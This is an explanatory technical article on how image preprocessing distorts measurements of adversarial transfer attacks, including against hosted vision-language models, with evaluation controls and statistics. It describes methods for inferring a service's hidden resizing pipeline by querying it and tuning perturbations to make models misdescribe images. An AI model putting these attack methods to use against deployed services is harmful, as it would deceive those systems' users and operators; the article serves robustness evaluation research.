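Published results cover parts of this comparison. Li and colleagues tested plain I-FGSM with and without the victims' official preprocessing. Jiang and Chen varied the attack but used one input size for each victim. Xie and colleagues' contest results come closest because they vary both the attack and the victim's resizing. These results resemble the fourth row, but the undefended network was one of the networks attacked, and the defence may have used different weights. For a victim the attacker has never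 seen, the third row seems more likely, because Input Diversity helped against the network that Xie and colleagues left out of the attack, even without random resizing in front of it.

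## Testing a victim whose preprocessing is unknown

The two-by-two comparison needs a victim whose resizing the evaluator can switch on and off. A model hosted on a company's servers doesn't allow this. The service may shrink an uploaded image, cut it into tiles or recompress it before it reaches the network, and the company can change these steps at any time. If only 15% of adversarial images fool a hosted model, the network may be robust, or the preprocessing may have erased most of the perturbations.

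In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested commercial image classifiers from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, whose preprocessing was unknown. They combined surrogates, training data and attacks in 180 ways and made 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification. Transfer was poor on average. One-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. No surrogate architecture stood out, although VGG networks had in Su and colleagues' laboratory tests.

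The services differed from laboratory victims in their networks, training data, expected images and returned labels. Amazon's service labelled a small handwritten zero as text, a number and a symbol, so even a correct answer can be hard to recognize. Because all of these differences were present at once, the low rates can't be attributed to preprocessing. But preprocessing could explain why transfer depended much more on a perturbation's Euclidean length than on its largest change, and why perturbations with a large maximum but a small length could transfer poorly. Such perturbations are concentrated in a few pixels, and shrinking the image would average much of them away. Mao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and longer perturbations may simply be stronger.

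### What the services document

Recent tests mostly target vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. Their developers now publish part of the preprocessing pipeline. OpenAI lists size limits for each model and each value of a "detail" setting, and Anthropic provides code that computes the size to which Claude resizes an image. Many of the limits are set as a number of image patches. For billing, a patch is a square 32 pixels wide at OpenAI and 28 pixels wide at Anthropic.

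The table applies these rules to a benchmark image and a large photograph, except in the GPT-4o "low" row, which relies on an outside inference described below.

| Model and setting | 299 by 299 image | 2,048 by 2,048 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, low | 512 by 512 | 512 by 512 |
| GPT-4o, high or auto | Fits in one 512-pixel tile | 768 by 768, in four tiles |
| GPT-5.4, low | Unchanged | Unchanged |
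| GPT-5.4, high or auto | Unchanged | 1,600 by 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Unchanged | 512 by 512 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Unchanged | 1,600 by 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, auto | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Claude, standard tier | Unchanged | About 1,092 by 1,092 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | Unchanged | About 1,932 by 1,932 |

The names of the settings don't reliably indicate how much detail they keep. For this photograph, "low" keeps more detail than "high" on GPT-5.4 but much less on GPT-6 Astra. If a user omits the setting, OpenAI applies "auto", which shrinks the photograph on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-6 Astra. Differences between the two models at their default settings may therefore come partly from preprocessing.

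The rules also change. In October 2025, Anthropic described a single limit of 1,568 pixels on the long edge or about 1,600 tokens (the units in which the model processes its input). Its high-resolution tier now allows 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. Google's *Media resolution* describes a setting for Gemini 3 and 4 that users can choose separately for each image in a prompt.

Small benchmark images avoid most of this because nearly all of these pipelines leave them at their original size. Using them makes the test cleaner but less like an attack on a phone photograph. Part of the pipeline is still unknown. For example, OpenAI's guide doesn't specify the interpolation method or whether the service recompresses uploads.

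Tiling can matter as much as the final size. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels. Resizing the whole image to 384 by 384 halves its height, but cutting it into four tiles first and resizing each to 384 by 384 leaves the height unchanged. A perturbation of horizontal stripes one pixel thick would vanish in the first pipeline and keep its full strength in the second.

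Knowing the scale isn't enough to predict how much detail the network will use. In the same paper, text in a screenshot reached two models at a similar scale. The model that kept the screenshot near its original size read the memory addresses in it correctly 81% of the time, while the tiled model never did. The paper attributes the difference to how the image encoders were trained.

### Inferring a hidden pipeline

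Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, inferred some of the undisclosed preprocessing steps from the models' answers. On certain synthetic images, a model's accuracy depends on how edges line up with the model's patches, so the pattern of mistakes can be used to infer the patch size and any earlier resizing. They concluded that GPT-4o resized square inputs to a fixed 512 by 512 pixels, while Claude 3.7 kept a variable resolution. The method also worked on open Qwen models, whose real settings anyone can check.

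Other evidence partly supports these conclusions. A guide on OpenAI's developer forum, *Using the Vision API*, also gives 512 pixels for the "low" setting, which Hu and colleagues used by default. They inferred patches of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini, half the widths the two companies use for billing. This would make sense if each token combined a two-by-two block of patches. The method assumes that the service doesn't crop the image, and it may fail if the resizing is random or depends on the image's content.

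Hu and colleagues then used the inferred pipelines in a targeted transfer attack. They altered the 1,000 NIPS 2017 images by at most 8 levels, with three open image encoders as surrogates. The victim described each image, and GPT-4.1 judged the description. An attack counted as a success only if the description matched the attacker's class and not the original one. Success rates, in percent:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
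|---|---|---|
| Ignores the victim's pipeline | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| Tuned to GPT-4o's pipeline | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Tuned to Claude 3.7's pipeline | 62.5 | 18.5 |

Tuning raised success on the intended victim by 8 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3.7. When the attack was tuned for GPT-4o, success on Claude 3.7 fell from 13.5% to 4.5%. Some of that fall was deliberate, because the attack was optimized both to succeed after one model's preprocessing and, with half the weight, to fail after the other's. To measure the effect of mismatched preprocessing alone, Hu and colleagues would have needed a version tuned to one pipeline without the penalty for succeeding under the other. The penalty probably also used up some of the perturbation budget, so knowing the pipeline might raise success by more than 8 and 5 points.

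They suggest that the tuned attack puts its signal in frequencies that one pipeline preserves and the other destroys. This explanation may be wrong for images tuned to GPT-4o. The contest's images are 299 by 299 pixels, and if Hu and colleagues uploaded them at that size, Anthropic's documented limits would not have triggered a resize that could destroy the signal. The attack would instead have produced perturbations that work better after enlargement, much like Zou and colleagues' images that become adversarial only when the victim scales them.

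The results suggest that resizing was not the main reason for Claude 3.7's low rate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were 65 points apart under the attack that ignored the pipelines, and 68 points apart when each attack was tuned to its own victim. If resizing had been the main obstacle on Claude 3.7, tuning should have narrowed the gap. The surrogates may have resembled GPT-4o's image encoder more closely, Claude 3.7 may have been more robust to this attack, or the inference may have missed an undisclosed preprocessing step.

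### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced both victims. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested more recent victims in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), with a budget of 16 levels. They counted an attack as successful when a language model scored the descriptions of the adversarial image and the attacker's chosen target image as more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. Their strongest attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 70.2% on Gemini 3.1 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. These rates can't be compared directly with Hu and colleagues' 18.5% on Claude 3.7, because the budget, the attack and the definition of success all differ.

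GPT-5.4 looks much more robust than GPT-4o, and the gap is even wider for an older attack, M-Attack, which scores 23.0% on GPT-5.4 and 68.1% on GPT-4o. Preprocessing could account for part of the difference. The attack appears to work on images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the evaluators uploaded them at that size, GPT-4o probably enlarged them to 512, while OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4 would have kept them at their original size, billed as 49 patches. The description of the tests gives the prompt but not the upload size or the detail setting. Wang, Ma and colleagues caution that several factors may influence differences between model versions.

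### Attacks that query the victim

Unknown preprocessing distorts measurements of query attacks too, and here the effect is easier to isolate. Sitawarin and colleagues ran an attack called HopSkipJump, which sees only the victim's predicted label, against a ResNet-18 behind various preprocessors. They compared the ordinary attack with versions that knew the preprocessor. The numbers are the average Euclidean size of the perturbation needed, on the 0-to-1 scale, so a smaller number means a stronger attack:

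| Preprocessor | Ordinary attack | Attack that knows the preprocessor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate the threat. Testing the ordinary attack on the bare network gives 3.6, which makes the attack look far more dangerous than it would be against a service that resizes. Testing the same attack on the full service gives 25.5, which makes the service look safe, although an attacker who knew about the resize would need only 6.0. In the resizing tests, even the weakest attack that used knowledge of the preprocessor beat the strongest one that didn't.

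With the centre crop, the ordinary attacks needed perturbations 8 to 16% larger, about the amount that would be lost with the discarded border. Surprisingly, with JPEG compression the informed attack needed less distortion than on the network without preprocessing. This may be because compression had already pushed some clean images towards the decision boundary, as Evans and colleagues argue.

Hiding the preprocessing pipeline gives little protection against an attacker who can query the victim. On public classifiers, Sitawarin and colleagues identified a common resize in about 49 queries on average, and an arbitrary one in 632. The attacker needs to do this only once and can then make any number of images. These queries make it less clear what counts as transfer. Hu and colleagues sent the victim no queries to optimize individual images, but they had already sent it many thousands to learn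 its pipeline. A paper that calls such an attack "transfer" should report those queries.

### Testing several plausible pipelines

An evaluator who doesn't know the victim's preprocessing can still measure how much it could matter. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of a face recognition network fixed and changed the software that finds and crops the face. The LowKey attack, computed with crops from the Centerface detector, succeeded on every image when the victim also used Centerface. With six other detectors, its success rate ranged from 22% to 84%. Changing the interpolation method did not change the success rate.

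The 22% is weak evidence about the network, because the same network failed every time when the photographs were cropped differently. Some of the spread between pipelines may come from the decision thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each pipeline. They don't report how often each pipeline fails to match unaltered photographs. Their perturbations may also have been larger than usual. A maximum change of 8 levels would give a PSNR of at least 30 decibels, but they report about 12.5.

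For LowKey with another detector, MTCNN, computing the attack over several crops and resizes at once raised worst-case success from 66% to 90%. The crops came from the same collection of detectors that the victims used, so the gain might be smaller against a detector outside that collection.

For a hosted vision-language model, the evaluator should first record the exact model version, the date, the upload's size and file format, and the detail setting. Recording the detail setting as "default" isn't enough, because its meaning differs between models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows the resized dimensions for a given model, upload size and setting. Uploading an image that already fits the model's size limits avoids the documented resize. A second run with full-size photographs shows what happens in ordinary use.

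The evaluator has to send clean images through the same service with the same settings as the adversarial images, because the detail setting can change accuracy even without an attack. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% of a set of image questions correctly at "low" and 79.0% at "auto". Hosted models can also give different answers to the same image even at temperature 0, which is meant to make replies repeatable, so the evaluator should send each image more than once.

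The next step is to pass the finished adversarial images through several plausible preprocessing pipelines and then to an open model. For a 2,048-pixel photograph, the candidates might be no resizing, reduction to 1,600, 1,092 or 512 pixels, and tiling, each with and without JPEG compression. The open model should accept variable sizes, as Qwen3-VL does. InternVL 3.5 would resize every whole image again to 448 pixels, which would hide much of the difference between the candidates.

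Suppose the hosted model's rate is 15%. If the open model's rate stays between 70% and 80% under every candidate pipeline, ordinary resizing and compression probably don't explain the 15%. If the open model's rate ranges from 10% to 80%, the 15% could be due to a robust network or to preprocessing that removed the perturbation, and the evaluator should report the whole range alongside it. The range isn't a confidence interval for the hosted model. The same pipeline can affect two networks very differently, as Räber and colleagues found with JPEG, so testing a second open model with a different image encoder is worth the extra computation.

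The evaluator should also keep the uploaded files. If the same files later give a clearly different rate under the same model name and settings, the service has probably changed, which would mean the old and new results come from different victims.

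## Separating pipeline loss from model difference, and reporting the result

An evaluator who has the victim's weights can measure the effect of each preprocessing step by switching it on and off and counting what changes. Five controls cover most of the possible faults, and none needs a new attack. They work best in the order given here, because a fault found by an early control would distort the results of later ones.

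### Clean accuracy through each pipeline

The evaluator first runs the clean images through every pipeline that will process the adversarial ones, and stores the predicted labels. Poor accuracy points to faults such as wrong normalization. The stored labels also show how many images the model misclassifies without any attack, which would otherwise be counted as successes.

Errors that the victim already makes on clean images can account for a very large share of the measured success rate. Zhao and colleagues made PGD images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels. One adversarially trained victim misclassified 22.1% of them and 22.2% of the clean images. A second adversarially trained victim misclassified 18.6% of both sets. The attack apparently added no errors to either network, but someone who saw only the success rates would think it worked about a fifth of the time.

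Zhao and colleagues print clean accuracy in the same table, so readers can see how many errors occur without an attack. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, and their table of gradient attacks has no row for clean images. Their adversarially trained victim has success rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% under FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, while the same attacks range from 17.7% to 37.4% on Inception v3. Clean errors would produce similarly flat rates across attacks. Low success rates on ordinary networks should also be compared with the clean error rate. If ViT misclassified 5% of the clean images, those errors could make up two thirds of its 7.5% rate under I-FGSM.

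High clean accuracy doesn't show that the perturbation reached the network. In *MissClick*, JPEG compression and light blur each lowered UGround's clean accuracy by less than a percentage point but cut untargeted attack success from 72.93% to below 17%.

### The largest pixel change in the saved files

The second control compares the integer pixel values of each saved adversarial file with those of its clean image. The clean image has to be the exact one the attack started from. If the attacker shrank a photograph before the attack and the evaluator shrinks the original photograph with a different library, any difference between the two resized images will look like part of the perturbation.

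Recording the largest change for each image, not just the maximum for the whole set, helps identify the error. Accidental JPEG compression makes this value vary from image to image, while a wrongly scaled budget makes it nearly the same for every image.

### The surrogate's weights behind the victim's pipeline

For the same-weights control, the evaluator tests the adversarial images on the surrogate again, but first applies the victim's rounding, file format, resize and crop. The normalization must still be the surrogate's, because the surrogate was trained with those constants. Since the weights stay the same, any fall in success comes from the pipeline.

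This isn't always fully possible. If the victim's pipeline delivers 299-pixel images and the surrogate accepts only 224, the evaluator has to leave out the final resize and say so. A convolutional surrogate can usually run at 299, but then the evaluator also needs to check its clean accuracy at that size.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's destruction rate gives this control a number. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network labels image $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the transformation. For clean images $x_k$ and adversarial images $x'_k$,

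$$d = \frac{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1-c(x'_k)\big)\,c(T(x'_k))}{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1-c(x'_k)\big)}.$$

This is the share of successful attacks that the transformation undoes, so retention is $1-d$.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3, printed the images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to the same network. They used 102 images per setting. One group was random. For the other, they chose images on which the attack had worked and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The "least-likely" attack is an iterative targeted attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely. Destruction rates:

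| Attack | Budget | Random images | Preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 levels | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 2 levels | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| I-FGSM | 16 levels | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| I-FGSM | 2 levels | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely | 16 levels | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely | 2 levels | 82.1% | 93.1% |

FGSM images had the lowest destruction rates, even though iterative attacks usually fool the attacked network more often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. The iterative attacks had higher destruction rates for the preselected images, so high confidence in the wrong answer didn't make their images more robust.

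They also applied simpler transformations to 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM images and less than 20% of the least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80 to 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial image.

The destruction rate is a limited measure of pipeline loss because it ignores errors that the transformation causes by itself. In the last row of the table, 6.9% of the attacks still worked after being photographed, but the network also misclassified 7.8% of the clean photographs, so photographing the images could by itself explain every attack that still worked. Counting only images that the network labels correctly both as $x_k$ and as $T(x_k)$ fixes this.

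For a targeted attack, the formula counts an image as surviving if the network gives it any wrong label, even if it isn't the attacker's target. The denominator can also be small. Judging by the reported accuracies, the 61.1% for FGSM at 2 levels was computed from about 36 images, so its 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points.

The measured survival rate also depends on the definition of survival. If the network's confidence in the attacker's class drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the image fails the confidence test that Panebianco and colleagues used for JPEG, but the attack still counts as intact under the destruction rate because the label is still wrong.

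### Why the same-weights loss can't be divided out

In this invented example, an evaluator makes 1,000 adversarial images on a surrogate and tests them on both networks, with and without the victim's pipeline. All 1,000 clean images pass the accuracy check, and the pipeline creates no new successes:

| Weights | Success without pipeline | Success with pipeline | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's | 100% | 90% | 90% |
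| Victim's | 44% | 33% | 75% |

The networks' true transfer rate is 44%. An evaluator who had measured only the 33% and the surrogate's 90% retention might estimate it as $33/0.9 = 36.7\%$, which recovers only about a third of the loss.

This is probably because transferred images tend to lie closer to the victim's decision boundary than to the surrogate's. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures the gap between the boundaries along the attack direction. When that gap is small, an image that crosses the surrogate's boundary will probably cross the victim's too.

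For example, suppose an attack moves three images 10 units in a direction that crosses the surrogate's boundary after 4 units. It crosses the victim's boundary after 6 units for the first image, 9 for the second and 13 for the third. Without the pipeline, all three images fool the surrogate and the first two fool the victim. If the pipeline shortens the useful part of the perturbation to 8 units, all three still fool the surrogate, but only the first fools the victim. Retention is 100% on the surrogate and 50% on the victim.

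A test with a real victim fits this account. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured the destruction rate of images made on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-34. It compared ordinary attacks with versions that average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For I-FGSM, averaging raised transfer from 59.9% to 87.2%. The averaged attacks also survived rotation, blur and JPEG much better, although the averaging used only noise. Both results would be expected if averaging moves images further beyond the victim's boundary.

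The pattern can reverse for minimum-distortion attacks, which stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary. After Xie and colleagues' one-pixel resize, only about 0.6% of DeepFool's successful images still fooled the same Inception v3 weights. If 2% of such images fooled another network after that resize, dividing by the 0.6% would give an impossible "true" transfer rate of over 300%. These attacks may transfer poorly even without preprocessing. In *Shield*, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images made on a ResNet-v2-50 barely lowered the accuracy of two other networks when the inputs were JPEG-compressed.

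A pipeline does not always weaken transfer visibly. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that JPEG and two other transformations hardly protected a ResNet-v2-50 from adversarial images made on a ResNet-v2-101, and that accuracy even fell under one attack. The images had only a weak effect before the transformations, so JPEG had little to undo, and the errors it introduced could have hidden what it did undo.

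Readers can also mistake same-weights results for transfer results. Zhao and colleagues' PGD images fooled a DenseNet-121 79.6% of the time and a VGG-19 72.7%. The same table lists success rates of 100.0% against a victim that reduces colours to 2 bits and 98.2% against one that resizes and pads images at random. Preprocessing is unlikely to raise a transfer rate that much, so these two victims probably used the surrogate's own weights. If they did, the figures don't show that preprocessing leaves transfer intact.

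The evaluator can therefore use the same-weights control to check whether the pipeline damages the perturbation. To measure how much the pipeline reduces transfer, the evaluator has to run the victim's own weights with and without it.

### Adding one step at a time

The invented example has a 67-point gap between 100% on the surrogate and 33% on the victim. Switching the pipeline first and the network second assigns 10 points to the pipeline and 57 to the network. Switching the network first assigns 11 points to the pipeline and 56 to the network, and both splits are valid.

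The same thing happens when an evaluator splits the pipeline into steps. TA-Bench switched on each victim's whole official pipeline at once, which gives a total but no breakdown. Suppose the victim's 11-point loss comes from a JPEG step followed by a resize:

| Steps switched on | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 44% |
| JPEG only | 37% |
| Resize only | 38% |
| Both | 33% |

If the evaluator adds JPEG first, JPEG lowers measured transfer by 7 points and the resize lowers it by another 4. If the resize comes first, it lowers transfer by 6 points and JPEG lowers it by another 5. The simplest explanation is that 20 of the 1,000 images would fail after either step alone, so the evaluator attributes those failures to whichever step comes first.

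Averaging over the two orders gives 6 points for JPEG and 5 for the resize. Jiang and Chen use the same kind of average when they attribute 4.4 points to random resizing with ordinary surrogates. It is the mean of 5.7 points for resizing alone and 3.1 points for resizing added to an attack that already shifted the image.

"Order" here means the order in which the evaluator switches the steps on. The pipeline must always perform the active steps in the same sequence, because resizing before JPEG compression instead of after it makes a different pipeline.

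Four steps have 16 combinations, which are practical to test because each needs only one forward pass per image. But some combinations are impossible or redundant. An ordinary JPEG encoder takes whole-number pixels, so it can't be tested without rounding, and a crop to 224 pixels does nothing to an image that is already that size. It makes sense to treat such pairs as one step.

Removing one step at a time from the full pipeline takes less compute. In the example, removing JPEG recovers 5 points and removing the resize recovers 4, for a total of 9 of the 11 points. The other 2 come from images on which either step alone would make the attack fail, so removing only one step doesn't recover them.

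### Random noise of equal size

The last control tests whether the victim's mistakes depend on the attack's direction or whether any change of the same size would cause them. The evaluator shuffles each perturbation's values among the pixels, adds the result to the clean image, and sends it through the same rounding, file format and pipeline. If the victim misclassifies 33% of the adversarial images and 2% of the images with shuffled perturbations, the size of the change alone explains very few of the mistakes.

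Shuffling usually makes a perturbation finer, so resizing and JPEG compression will weaken the shuffled noise more than they weaken the attack. Mirroring the perturbation left to right keeps its size and fineness, but may also preserve textures that fool the network. Running both the shuffled and mirrored versions gives a rough range.

Dziugaite and colleagues ran a related control that used shuffled JPEG changes as noise, so the noise matched the compression rather than the attack. An evaluator can run the same test on rounding or any other step that doesn't change the image size.

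### The uncertainty of a paired difference

Every comparison with and without the pipeline uses the same images, and the uncertainty calculation should take advantage of that. In another invented test of 1,000 images:

| | Succeeds with pipeline | Fails with pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without pipeline | 380 | 60 |
| Fails without pipeline | 20 | 540 |

The transfer rate falls from 44% to 40%. Of the 440 original successes, 380 remain, so retention is $380/440 = 86.4\%$. Dividing the two rates gives 90.9%, which overstates retention because the 40% includes 20 new successes.

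Only the 80 images whose result changed affect the difference. With $b = 60$ losses, $c = 20$ gains and $n = 1000$ images, the approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 4.0 \pm 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

If the evaluator treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of images, the margin would be 4.3 points, and a real loss could appear to be due to chance. Readers who are given only the two rates have to use this weaker calculation, so a paper should also report $b$ and $c$.

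The matching significance test is McNemar's, which compares paired yes-or-no results using only the pairs that disagree (*TRIAGE*). *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* gives the usual statistic, which here is $(60-20)/\sqrt{60+20} = 4.5$, far above the conventional threshold of 1.96. This statistic assumes both counts are large.

When few images change outcome, the p-value can depend heavily on the version of McNemar's test. For 6 losses and 1 gain, the usual version gives 0.059, the exact version gives 0.125, and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.070. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours the mid-p and usual versions over the exact one, which is too cautious.

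The simple interval is also unreliable when few images change. If none of 1,000 images changes, it gives a loss of zero plus or minus zero, but a sample of that size can't rule out a small loss. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reviews replacements, including a version of Wilson's score interval for paired rates.

Repeating the attack with new random seeds doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times, 16 of the attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no randomness. A different sample of images could still have changed their transfer rates by a few percentage points.

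An interval computed over images applies only to the victim tested. Jiang and Chen found that Input Diversity lowered the success of attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate by 6.1 points on Inception v3 and 19.0 on ConvNeXt-B, with margins of about 2 and 2.6 points. They counted only images that the victim classified correctly when clean. To generalize across victims, they resampled the four victims and found an average loss of 12.1 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 16.9. A pipeline's effect can also vary between victims, so testing thousands of images on one network doesn't replace testing several networks.

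### What to report

A paper needs only a few lines to make its transfer rate reproducible:

- **Budget space:** the size, norm and pixel range, the image size at which the limit applies, and the largest change in the saved files.
- **Rounding rule:** nearest, truncated or none.
- **File format and quality:** for JPEG, also the colour subsampling.
- **Resizing library and filter:** the version, the interpolation method and whether antialiasing was on.
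- **Crop:** its size and position, for both surrogate and victim.
- **Order of steps:** from the attacker's array to the victim's first layer.
- **Where success was scored:** on the array or the reloaded file, before or after the victim's preprocessing, and over which images.

The table below gives the likely direction of the bias when a paper reports a transfer rate but leaves some of this out. "Too high" and "too low" refer to transfer between the two networks, except where the table mentions a deployed victim.

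| Unstated | Possible bias | Rerun that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean errors | Too high in an untargeted test over all images | Score the clean images through the same pipeline |
| Budget space | Too low if the limit applied to normalized values, too high if a converted limit applied to 0-to-1 pixels | Measure the largest change in the saved files |
| Saved file or direct array | A direct array can be too high for a deployed victim | Save as PNG, reload, and compare the same images |
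| Rounding rule | Too low for minimum-distortion attacks, usually small at 8 or 16 levels | Save with each rule and compare with the unrounded array |
| File format | JPEG usually lowers the rate, but its own errors can raise it | Save the original arrays as PNG and as JPEG, with clean copies of both |
| Victim's resize and crop | Too high for a deployed victim if the test left them out | Run the victim's weights with and without them |
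| Resizing filter | Antialiasing lowers the rate for fine perturbations when the image shrinks | Switch antialiasing on and off |
| Where success was scored | Either way, especially for attacks that act only after preprocessing | Score every attack's images before and after the victim's preprocessing |

The first rerun for Wang and colleagues' 37.4% on Inception v3 would be to run the 1,000 clean images through the network exactly as the adversarial ones were. This requires no attack and would show how many of the 374 errors occur without one. Saving the images as PNG comes later, because rounding removes little of a perturbation built in steps of 1.6 levels with a budget of 16. Testing the effect of input size takes the most work because it requires a new set of adversarial images at 299 pixels.
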